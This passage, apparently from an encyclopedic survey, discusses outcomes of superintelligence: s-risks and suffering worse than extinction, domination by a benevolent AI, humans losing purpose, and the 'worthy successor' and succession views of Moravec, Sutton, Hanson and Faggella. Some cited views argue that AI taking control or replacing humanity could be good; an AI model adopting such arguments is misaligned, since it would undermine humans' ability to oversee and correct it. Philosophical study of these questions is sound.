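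Reversing a system's goal by mistake could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. If a system contains a detailed description *V* of everything people value, and its goal is to maximize *V*, a small error could make it pursue −*V* instead. The same description would give it exact information about what people hate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that designers avoid this by never giving a system a complete description of human values.

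The chance of a near miss depends on how designers tend to fail. A good life needs many things at once, and the lack of one can spoil it, so there are many ways to be nearly right. But people's dislike of agony is among the most obvious facts about them, and a design process good enough to capture the value of survival would probably capture that too. The dangerous mistakes lie between failure so complete that the AI doesn't care about people and success good enough to avoid cruelty, and nobody has shown how wide that range is.

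### Cruel rulers

Baumann uses the term "agential s-risk" for cases in which an agent causes harm on purpose. The motives he lists include sadism, hatred of rival groups, revenge and wartime threats. He considers cruel or psychopathic leaders especially dangerous and cites Hitler and Stalin as examples.

Past tyrants depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse or rebel, and their victims could at least die. Advanced technology could remove both limits. Sotala and Gloor imagined states that keep criminals alive indefinitely to continue punishing them, and owners who heal their slaves to injure them again. They also imagined games full of conscious characters that exist to be killed. Players of current games often kill thousands of opponents, so the characters might far outnumber the players.

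A well-meant settlement could have the same effect. Suppose the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give everyone alive a planet and never to interfere with what the owners do there. If one in a million of the 8 billion owners used their planet to torture others, there would be 8,000 planets of torture. The rate is invented, but it would have to be extremely low for there to be none.

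A dictator with an obedient superintelligence is a borderline case of a negative singularity, because the machine has the superhuman ability but a human makes the decisions, though this distinction would matter little to the victims. Baumann hoped that sadism would be rare and that laws and social pressure might restrain it, but they would not restrain a ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

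### A scale on which extinction is zero

Bostrom classed both execution and life imprisonment as "terminal" risks. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that a later chart of his also allowed for a worse severity, "hellish", but that he gave no examples of it. As an example for a single person, they gave long torture without hope of rescue, followed by death. For a civilisation, they gave survival in which most people suffer enormously for most of their lives.

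There is some evidence that people regard certain conditions as worse than death. In a survey of seriously ill hospital patients by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016), most respondents put incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed in that category. The patients were imagining these conditions, and people often cope better than they expect. Slum dwellers in Calcutta, for example, reported being more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might guess. But on average, people never fully recover their earlier well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce. In countries that allow euthanasia, some people choose death over living with their condition, which is stronger evidence than a survey.

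If a life can be worse than no life, simple arithmetic is enough to argue that abuse by successors would be worse than extinction. A mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and no life 0. Dying might be horrible, and extinction would deprive 8 billion people of the rest of their lives, but it can happen only once, and every year after it scores 0. A world of 3 billion mostly happy people and 5 billion mostly unhappy ones scores −2 billion, and it can add another −2 billion with every generation.

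The same point follows from the comparison between losing control and extinction, where *k* stood for the share of the long future's value that the successors' world would keep. If that world is worse than nothing, *k* is negative. If the loss of control is permanent and the future is worth 10,000 times the remaining lives of people now alive, *k* = −1 makes the outcome about twice as bad as extinction, and *k* = −10 about eleven times as bad. *k* could fall very far before reaching the limits set by energy, matter and time. Sotala and Gloor cited an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, which is more than a quadrillion times the present human population. If one in a billion of those minds suffered terribly, the victims would outnumber everyone now alive by more than a million to one.

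Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats the power to create new beings as a basic risk factor because an abuser with that power can make more victims. Abuse of a fixed population could be dreadful and very long, but its scale would be small by comparison.

A period of misery need not make a whole future worse than extinction. Suppose the world of 3 billion happy and 5 billion miserable people lasts for 1,000 years, and then a population of 8 billion is all happy for the next 100,000 years. With lives of 80 years, the bad period scores −25 billion and the good one +10 trillion. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would much prefer this history to extinction. On that view, a future is worse than extinction only if suffering outweighs happiness across all the lives that will ever follow.

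But happiness and suffering need not count equally. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay uses the term "exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. In the example, the total falls below zero once a miserable life counts for more than about 160 happy ones. Even if they agreed on every fact about that history, someone with a rate of 10 would prefer it to extinction, while someone with a rate of 1,000 would prefer extinction.

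People who see no value in creating happy lives reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They don't think it is a loss if extinction prevents billions of people from existing, but they still think it would be a great evil for billions to live in agony. Philosophers have had trouble turning this intuition into a consistent theory, because the theory must treat creating a happy life as neutral and creating a miserable one as bad.

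### Suffering that no good can outweigh

In *Pessimism about the future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that most people believe the extinction of sentient life on Earth would be bad overall. He argues that pessimism is no less reasonable, because there may be a discontinuity in value, with some things, such as agonizing torture, so bad that no amount of good can compensate for them.

If Crisp is right, a future with enough torture in it is worse than extinction, however many happy lives it also contains. This conclusion applies well beyond abusive successors. People torture one another now and probably still would in a fairly good human future, so on the strictest version of the view, even that future might be worse than extinction. Crisp concludes that pessimists may agree with optimists that sentient life should be protected, but for quite different reasons.

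The usual objection to discontinuities, which Crisp discusses, is the spectrum problem. It seems worse for a thousand people to suffer very slightly milder pain for a year than for one person to be in agony for a year, and worse still for a million people to suffer slightly milder pain than that. After enough small steps, a huge number of people have mild headaches. If each step made things worse, the headaches are worse than the original agony. But enough happiness could surely make up for the headaches, so it should also be able to make up for the agony, which is less bad.

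To escape this, a defender of discontinuity must reject one of the steps and hold that some pain is so bad that no number of slightly milder pains could match it, even though a sufferer could barely tell the difference. That is hard to believe, but so is the claim that enough headaches could be worse than a year of agony. Some philosophers would rather give up the rule that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

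Risk is another difficulty for the view. If no good can outweigh torture, it is unclear why any good should outweigh a small chance of it. Nearly everything people do, including having a child, has some tiny chance of leading to someone's agony. A strict follower of the view would have to choose whatever made torture least likely and use other considerations only to break ties. Defenders can say that very small chances don't count, but then they need to explain how small a chance must be before it can be ignored.

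Crisp also considers the objection that great goods could compensate for moments of torture spread over a long life. Many people would accept an hour of agony for fifty extra years of health, and it seems odd to tell them that they had made a mistake. In this example, the same person bears the pain and receives the benefit. In an abusive future, some people would suffer and any happiness would go to others.

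Knutsson's argument centres on that difference and doesn't depend on a discontinuity. He compares two drivers who speed, putting pedestrians at slightly greater risk. One is rushing an injured person to hospital to prevent a lifetime of pain, and the other only wants to give somebody a more intense pleasure. The second driver's speeding seems much harder to justify, because he risks terrible harm to people who haven't agreed to it, for a benefit that goes to someone else and relieves nobody's suffering.

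Gambling on a vast future has the same features. Future people can't consent, and the good future and the terrible one would contain different individuals, so the victims of the terrible one wouldn't have had a chance at the good one. Knutsson thinks this makes it especially wrong to risk extreme suffering for the sake of new happy lives. He doesn't consider the absence of those lives a disaster, just as he wouldn't consider a lifeless planet one. A reader who thinks an empty universe is a tragic waste will reject that last claim, but can still accept that it matters who bears the risk.

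### Low odds and very large harms

Many people accept that abuse could be worse than extinction but think it too unlikely to worry about, because few goals require human suffering. A machine pursuing energy, materials or mathematical proofs has no reason to imprison people, and keeping them alive takes resources it could use for something else.

History gives some support to this optimism. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, wrote that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals on factory farms because the meat is cheap, and may stop if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper, much as machinery reduced the demand for forced labour. The researcher Carl Shulman argued more abstractly that an advanced civilisation might turn some of its matter into whatever produced the most pleasure, or the most suffering, for each unit of energy. This could add more to the total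 pleasure or suffering in the universe than all ordinary lives. If both take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave the universe with more pleasure than pain. This wouldn't help if a single ruler without compassion let no one produce the pleasure, and an extortioner could use the same technology to make much worse threats.

Althaus and Gloor conceded that, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, they expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more. But they thought some acquaintances were overconfident in putting the ratio at a million to one. They also acknowledged that indifferent machines might accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones.

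Their main reply was that the chances of the different routes to vast suffering add up. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. The routes aren't independent, since many require that artificial minds can suffer. More importantly, ten routes can make the total at most ten times the chance of the likeliest one. If each has a chance of one in 10,000, the total is only about 0.1%, so it still depends mostly on how likely each route is.

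Sotala and Gloor claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity. They gave reasons to think that various routes to s-risks are possible, but no calculation to establish the comparison. Baumann called his own examples "informed guesses" and left open how likely they are. All of these probabilities are judgements, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to measure how often it leads to abuse.

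An unlikely outcome can still matter if the harm is great enough. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance and counts as 1 unit of harm, while an abusive future has a chance of one in 1,000 and counts as 100 units. Multiplying chance by harm gives 0.05 for extinction and 0.1 for abuse, so abuse is the more serious risk. Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. Baumann answered that the wager relies on tiny probabilities, and that the chance of vast suffering isn't tiny. He also thought that such suffering might not exceed present suffering by as many orders of magnitude as people assume. But if the chance of abuse in the example were one in 100,000, its figure would fall to 0.001, a fiftieth of the figure for extinction. No available evidence shows whether one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 is closer to the truth.

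## The view that being left behind is a loss even if humans are treated well

In the mildest negative singularity, the successors keep everyone safe and comfortable while pursuing their own aims. Anyone who judges a future by how happy its people are might find little wrong with this one.

Some people would even welcome being left behind if they were treated well. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that humans might one day survive only if computers let them, and that "if we're lucky", computers might keep them as pets. In 2015 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time.

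People who would refuse the offer have different reasons. One is that they object to having a master, even a kind one. Another is that human life would lose much of its point if greater minds did everything important. A third is that the successors might stop treating humans well, and humans would have no way to make them continue. Someone can accept any of these reasons and reject the other two.

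### Domination by a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced the idea to the Romans, who thought that having a *dominus*, or master, made a person unfree. Their example was a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him.

On a rival view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two awkward results. A slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and so avoiding the whip. A colony that its distant rulers mostly ignored becomes less free after independence if its own government passes more laws than they did.

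Pettit avoids both results by defining domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices on an arbitrary basis. On one common reading, power is arbitrary when the people it affects don't control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but he does so on her instructions, so he isn't her master. By contrast, Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the lightly taxed American colonists were in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. Sidelined humans would be in the colonists' position even if their successors took nothing from them.

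In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applied Pettit's argument to superintelligence. Sparrow argued that people would not be free even if a friendly AI interfered only when this was in their interests, since a benevolent dictator might do the same and his subjects would still be free only as long as he allowed it. Nor would it be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and carry it out, because power is compatible with freedom only if people who remain unconvinced can stop it. Citizens can overthrow their government as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence able to thwart every attempt to limit its power.

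The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He admitted that this case pushes intuitions about liberty to their limits, but he still called the AI's power domination, because it could harm people if it wanted to. He thought people would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to turn against their interests, and he doubted that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

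Sparrow also used Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who knew they were at a superintelligence's mercy would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to whoever feeds them. They would have to plan their lives around how it might react, even if it never punished anyone.

Democracies already give a good deal of power to experts, for example in central banks and constitutional courts. This works because legislatures can monitor the experts, judge their results and take the power back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tested a superintelligence with a limited role in government against six requirements and found structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the system's scope and coping better when something goes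 wrong. Rost thought political philosophy would need new theory to address the other two, which are failures to give citizens reasons they can follow and to leave them able to contest decisions. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell that it goes against their interests. A human council with a legal veto over plans it couldn't understand would have to ask the superintelligence to explain them.

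The argument from domination may have implausible implications. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God, whom nobody can overthrow or face as an equal. If the argument is sound, people should hope that there is no God, and no wise and kind alien civilisation able to interfere on Earth. If such a civilisation exists, and the power to interfere is enough for domination, humans are already unfree without knowing it.

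Luck imagined a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy. He argued that an AI able to stop this would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. He concluded that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something has the power to interfere with them but would use it only when that was right. Parents have a similar power over their children. He wasn't confident that a friendly AI would deserve this power.

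Luck's example shows that avoiding domination doesn't justify every sacrifice, but domination may still be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about parents. Family life is valuable as a whole, yet laws that gave children rights improved it by reducing parents' arbitrary power. Children eventually outgrow that power, but sidelined humans never would.

An older objection, which may go back to William Paley in 1785, is that domination is just a more obscure name for a lack of security against interference. Pettit replied that an exceptionally kind master can make a slave secure without ceasing to be a master. Republicans want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. Pettit's reply will not persuade someone who thinks the slave loses nothing if the master is certain to stay kind. *The Veto Variable* (2026) leaves open whether sovereignty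 has any value beyond protecting people's welfare. The paper also points out that a human veto over an AI, usable at any time and for any reason, is itself arbitrary power. If the AI is the kind of being that can be unfree, the veto is also wrong under Pettit's principle.

### Goodwill that humans cannot enforce

Even someone who sees nothing wrong with a permanently kind master has to ask how long the kindness would last. The 2003 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* uses the words "You are in their hands" to describe how it feels to depend on someone else's decision with no legal or physical recourse.

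A small yearly risk becomes large over a long future. If *h* is the chance that the successors' goodwill ends in any given year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *h*)*ᵗ*. If *h* is one in 1,000, goodwill has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *h* would have to be about one in 9.5 million.

These figures assume that the risk never falls. If it starts at one in 1,000 a year and halves every century, the chance that goodwill never ends is about 82%. The risk might well fall, because a superintelligence could guard its goals against change and copy them exactly into the systems that replace it. The same stability that would stop humans from regaining power could therefore also preserve the successors' kindness. No one knows whether a constant or a falling risk is more realistic.

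In his interview with Gizmodo, Brin suggested making goodwill more likely by having AIs spend years in small robot bodies as foster children in human homes. They would come to see themselves as human, and after some adolescent rebellion they would still love "mum and dad". He pointed out that this way of making intelligent beings has already worked billions of times. But human children grow up to be roughly their parents' equals, and the law protects parents from the cruel ones. When Brin discussed human elites in the same interview, he wanted the public to be able to watch them and expose abuse, rather than rely on their goodwill. Such scrutiny would do little against successors who had nothing to fear from exposure.

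Humans might also become less able to cope with losing their successors' goodwill. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a future of "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because deciding is tiring. After several generations, people might have forgotten how to run a farm or a government, so their AI successors could do great harm just by ceasing to help.

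### Losing the main part in the story

Some people would feel a loss even if they were sure that the successors' help would never end. The Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, is a good test of this. Its people are healthy, rich and free to do almost anything, and usually live for about four centuries. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its main ships and population centres.

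In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that nobody in the Culture is exploited and that human work has become a kind of play or hobby. But people hate to feel useless, and he thought they would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty. The Culture therefore has an organisation that does good works among less fortunate civilisations, which lets its people feel "vicariously useful".

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, argued that good treatment isn't enough for the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who live alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children arrive in Narnia to fight a witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children are "just along for the ride". Similarly, the Culture's humans need to be needed, but any Mind could do their good works better and faster.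 The Culture also has very complicated games, but Yudkowsky objected that these have no lasting consequences for the players' lives.

Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would prefer to have the same technology, wealth, health and freedom without any Minds. Someone might object that this is impossible because the Minds produce the wealth. He replied that anyone who says this concedes his point, because they are treating the Minds as a drawback to accept for the sake of the wealth. He was willing to allow greater minds eventually, but he wanted existing people to grow into such minds first, at a pace that was good for them, and then decide what other beings to create. Otherwise, he thought, superintelligences should stay off the humans' "playing field", or new people of human ability should have emotions that didn't make them feel overshadowed.

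Letting people grow might not solve the problem. A commenter on the essay pointed out that among billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind as fast as possible. That person would soon overshadow everyone else, and it would be odd to hold anyone back just because their neighbours weren't ready.

It is also unclear how many people have a leading role to lose. Most of the 8 billion people alive today will never make a scientific discovery or change the course of history, and many have good lives because of their families, friends and work. A nurse doesn't usually feel diminished because somebody else won a Nobel Prize. But her patients need her, and in the Culture a machine could look after them better. People can also take pride in achievements like the Moon landings that they didn't work on, because other humans did. Even if everyone in the Culture were happy, people would still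 have lost both this source of pride and the experience of being needed.

*The Culture novels as a dystopia* offers a harsher reading, in which the Minds have absolute control and use human agents only for show, since machine agents would be more effective. If so, people who feel useful are mistaken, and some readers would count the deception as a further harm. Banks was less troubled by humans' lack of an important role. He wrote that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not".

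### A good life without being needed

Several contributors to the 1998 exchange on the singularity imagined successors who wouldn't overshadow people. Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity and to be barely aware of those who did. Nielsen thought that very intelligent machines might not want to run everything, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. The machines might dominate some niche that people don't occupy, and humans would remain "number one" in much of ordinary life. People might even harness parts of the machines' activity, as they have harnessed the mould that makes penicillin, though Nielsen added that, from another point of view, the mould has harnessed us.

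This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal to keep superintelligences off the playing field, and it is probably the most attractive form of being left behind. A village that had never met a successor could still have its own politics, inventions and heroes. Pettit would compare it to the neglected colony, since the successors could end the arrangement whenever they chose. But if the successors' power is no more visible than that of Luck's distant aliens, it is harder to say what the villagers have lost.

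People who live alongside the successors and can ask them for help face a different problem. Vinge suggested in 1998 that, after the singularity, humans might be able to achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?"

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a long attempt to answer that question. The Astral Codex Ten blog's *Book Review* describes most earlier fictional utopias as shallow by comparison, because they still contain problems that people merely handle better. According to the abstract of *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" society, in which AI could do almost anything better than people, including the work they do to improve themselves. He considers the loss of jobs fairly superficial, because some groups in the past have lived well without them. He finds it more troubling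 that every kind of effort could become pointless. For example, nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines could keep everybody fit.

Bostrom argues that much of what makes life good doesn't depend on being needed. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals and belong to families and traditions. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists other possible sources of meaning he proposes, including "the gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you personally to do something. If a friend asks you to write a song for her wedding without any help, a machine can't do that for you, even if it can write a better song. Friends could give one another any number of such purposes.

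These purposes are real, though they would rarely satisfy someone who wanted to cure a disease. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complained that Bostrom leaves his main question unanswered after a long build-up. Another reviewer quoted there noted that the book assumes an AI that does exactly what people ask. Arena Magazine also called it a fantasy that humans would rule a "solved" universe while keeping the desires they evolved on the African savanna. If Bostrom is right, people could live well after machines surpass them as long as people still give the orders, but his argument is much less reassuring if their successors ignore those orders.

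### Evidence from chess, Go and mathematics

Successors would both surpass humans and rule them, but either can happen without the other. A chess engine can beat the world champion without having any power over him, and a mediocre colonial governor can rule people cleverer than he is. Pettit's argument and the worry about goodwill are about being ruled, while Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about being surpassed. Only Yudkowsky's complaint can be tested in fields where machines are already better than people.

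People kept playing chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In December 2022 the website Chess.com announced that it had reached 100 million members. That number counts accounts, including those of people who rarely play, and the internet, the pandemic and a popular television drama all helped chess grow. The figure doesn't show that engines made the game more attractive, but it is strong evidence against the idea that people lose interest in an activity once a machine does it better.

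The evidence about skill in Go is better. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and the new moves tended to be better than before. Some of the improvement may come from copying the machines, but the players clearly hadn't stopped trying.

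Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. He had lost his lifelong ambition to be the best at Go, which most players never had. Figures for average skill don't show how many other players feel the same way he did.

AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics too. Mathematicians have more to lose than chess players in one respect, because a theorem needs to be proved only once and mathematics has no separate competition for humans. How much they lose depends on what they want from the work. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were dissatisfied. William Thurston, a Fields Medallist, argued in 1994 that they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that their dissatisfaction had little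 to do with doubts about the proof. A machine proof still leaves mathematicians the work of understanding the result, and may even give them more of that work, but this is little comfort to a student who has spent three years hoping to prove the theorem first.

All three examples come from a world that humans run. Chess federations forbid players to consult engines during a game, organisers decide who may enter a tournament, and audiences pay to watch people. The engine gains nothing by winning and has no control over the players' homes, incomes or laws, and anyone can switch it off.

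People could keep playing chess for the same reasons after machines mastered it, because it was already a game. The outcome was different for work whose results other people needed. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did long calculations by hand. Electronic machines took over the work and the occupation disappeared, though some people still do mental arithmetic for fun. Successors might leave humans every game they have enjoyed and still make all the decisions that affect life outside those games.

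## The view that being replaced by better successors can be good

Some AI researchers and futurists think of superintelligent machines as humanity's children, and parents don't usually feel wronged when their children outdo them. These writers would consider a future run by such machines a success, a few of them even if no humans were left.

### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its best-known name in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He thought people already pass on much through culture rather than genes, and that machines would soon be able to carry on that culture by themselves. People would benefit from the machines' labour for a while, but eventually the machines would seek their own fortunes and humans, like aged parents, would "silently fade away". Moravec also described how a robot surgeon might copy a living brain into a computer layer by layer, so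 someone who didn't want to fade away could join the machines.

In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on AI, urged people to prepare for the machines' rise rather than resist it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes another 2023 event, where Sutton argued that giving advanced AI agents autonomy might one day be desirable and even necessary.

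In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued in four steps that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. First, humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

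The step from intelligence to power is the weakest. Physicists designed the first atomic bombs, but politicians decided whether to use them. Even if every step holds, the argument is only a forecast, and Sutton acknowledged that succession could turn out well or badly. His reasons for welcoming it come from the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can produce an intelligent child but can't explain the child's intelligence. Designed minds could understand and redesign one another, and Sutton ranked their arrival among the four great stages of the universe. He thought people could choose to regard such minds as their offspring or as strangers.

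Patel replied that kinship wasn't enough to make people comfortable. Nazis were human, but nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he thought the present situation was "pretty bad". If he is right, many people have less to lose than they suppose. But they would still need a reason to expect something better. Patel pointed out that Russians who were tired of the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change they would get.

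In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Robin Hanson argued that AIs will literally be humanity's descendants. He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of people shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argued that most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. In his account, developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build. Evolution made people wary of powerful strangers who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, so Hanson thinks it is a mistake to treat future AIs as an alien invasion.

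In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he accepted that, under this definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. He wrote that the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of your features, need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

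AIs may meet fewer of the conditions on this list than Hanson suggests. Human children are descendants too, so AIs that crowded them out would fail the condition about harm. The contrast between rivals and descendants also no longer holds if change is fast, because the AIs would share the world with the people who built them. Hanson allowed for this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), where he wrote that people alive today might come into conflict with their own much-changed descendants.

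A reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that calling AIs "descendants" gives nobody a reason to care about them as they care about their grandchildren. Evolutionary theory doesn't provide a reason either, because using contraception isn't a moral mistake even though natural selection favours people who leave more descendants.

### Whether humans stay

Supporters of succession disagree about what should become of humans. Hanson hopes they can live comfortably alongside the machines. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also for Quillette, he argued that AIs could multiply so easily that competition would keep their wages near subsistence. Enslaving them would therefore gain humans little and might provoke a revolt, but humans could live well by owning other things, such as land, energy and patents. The AIs' share of wealth might still grow until humans no longer ran civilisation.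 Hanson saw no unfairness in this if the AIs rose by the same rules that now decide which humans are in charge. He admitted elsewhere that a peaceful retirement was far from certain if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

Sutton also seems to expect humans to have some part in the future. In a speech that BetaKit reported in *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he recommended "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals and all benefit. He told Patel that change should be voluntary. Both ideas require humans who can cooperate or refuse, though neither guarantees that humans will last.

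The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is less concerned with human survival. He wants to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he insists that humans, with their "opposable thumbs", will not always be the centre of all moral value. A worthy successor might look after humans, but it could be worthy even if they disappeared. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about the idea, at which the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI could simply be a tool for people.

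Other writers want AIs to govern for the sake of humans. Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, distinguishes "true successionism", which would let AIs kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", which puts human interests first but holds that well-designed AIs in power might serve them best. He rejects true successionism and finds handoverism plausible. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, these people could no longer check would-be tyrants. Robot soldiers that themselves supported democracy would restore that check, but democracy's survival would then depend on AIs.

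Alexander also considers giving every citizen an AI representative that votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge. Citizens could override their representatives, so they would still decide their own future as long as the override worked. If voters instead elected an AI president and could never remove it, they would be sidelined even if it governed well.

*Being Against Handoverism* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejecting government by AI. Amodei thinks the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, because a society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency even if an autocrat would make better decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the essay, also opposes handing power to AI, but he thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

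### Whose judgement makes an outcome negative

If people reject good changes simply because they are unfamiliar, an outcome that people today would reject is not necessarily bad. Hanson argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He expects economic and technical change to become more than fifty times faster within about a century, and culture to keep pace. At fifty times today's speed, a decade would bring as much change as 500 years at today's pace. Even without AI, people in the future might then have values we would find repellent.

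A European villager from the year 1300 would probably have been appalled by religious toleration and women in parliament, but he would have been delighted to hear that most children now live to adulthood. Argument could have overcome some of his objections. If he thought that tolerating heretics caused plague, he might have changed his mind on learning about bacteria. If he thought it was wrong to hurt innocent people, he already had a reason to oppose slavery, whether or not he had noticed it. People today can defend these changes with reasons he could recognise. They might have no such reasons if his descendants had merely stopped caring about something he loved.

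The approval of later generations is weak evidence that a change was good. Suppose a society's values are a point on a line that moves one step left or right at random each century, and people judge past societies by how far their values were from present ones. Values typically move √*n* steps in *n* centuries, so those from nine centuries ago are typically three steps away and those from a hundred centuries ago ten. History therefore looks like progress towards the present even though nothing has improved. Successors could approve of humanity's replacement for the same reason, whatever their values were.

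The villager's mistakes show that a generation's first reaction is a poor test of whether a future is good, but they don't show that its values are worthless. A better test is whether people today would reject that future after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. They would still be judging by their own standard, but they could accept a strange future if they had good reason to welcome it. They might reject a world in which successors had altered people until they were content, if the only argument for the alterations was that the altered people approved of them.

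In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Joseph Carlsmith examines a related charge from Hanson, that people who fear future AIs more than future humans are merely favouring their own group. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, these people expect AIs to be more likely than future humans to murder, steal or overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks neither expectation is true, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice.

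The argument depends on whether those expectations are true. Future humans would probably still have brains much like ours, feel pain and sexual attraction, and love their children, all of which limit how far their values can drift. AIs learn from human culture but need not share any of those limits. Even if Hanson were right that future humans and AIs are equally likely to have terrible values, this could be a reason to fear future humans more rather than AIs less.

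Some goods might be beyond human understanding even after long reflection. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines that ants have shaped humans' purposes to suit the ants. In one of his stories the humans never develop science, and the ants would presumably see nothing missing. Humans could likewise fail to see the value of what a superintelligence might achieve. But the ants also couldn't have told science from an endless project to count grains of sand. If humans can't recognise a good in any way, they can't use it to choose a worthy successor over a worthless one.

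This is a reason to take time over the choice. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argued that humanity should study how values change before allowing them to change much, and should be ready to spend more than ten years out of a billion on this. A thousand-year delay would take up a millionth of a billion-year future, so if value accrues evenly over that time, the delay is worth it if it raises the expected value of the rest by more than about one part in a million. The commenter acknowledged the danger that humanity would never finish studying and would permanently stifle the future. The case for delay also assumes that civilisation can last that long. Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, presents Hanson's more recent warning that the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

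### Three views of extinction

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres asked why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone, and sorted the possible answers into three views. The views rest on a distinction between going extinct, the process, and being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths.

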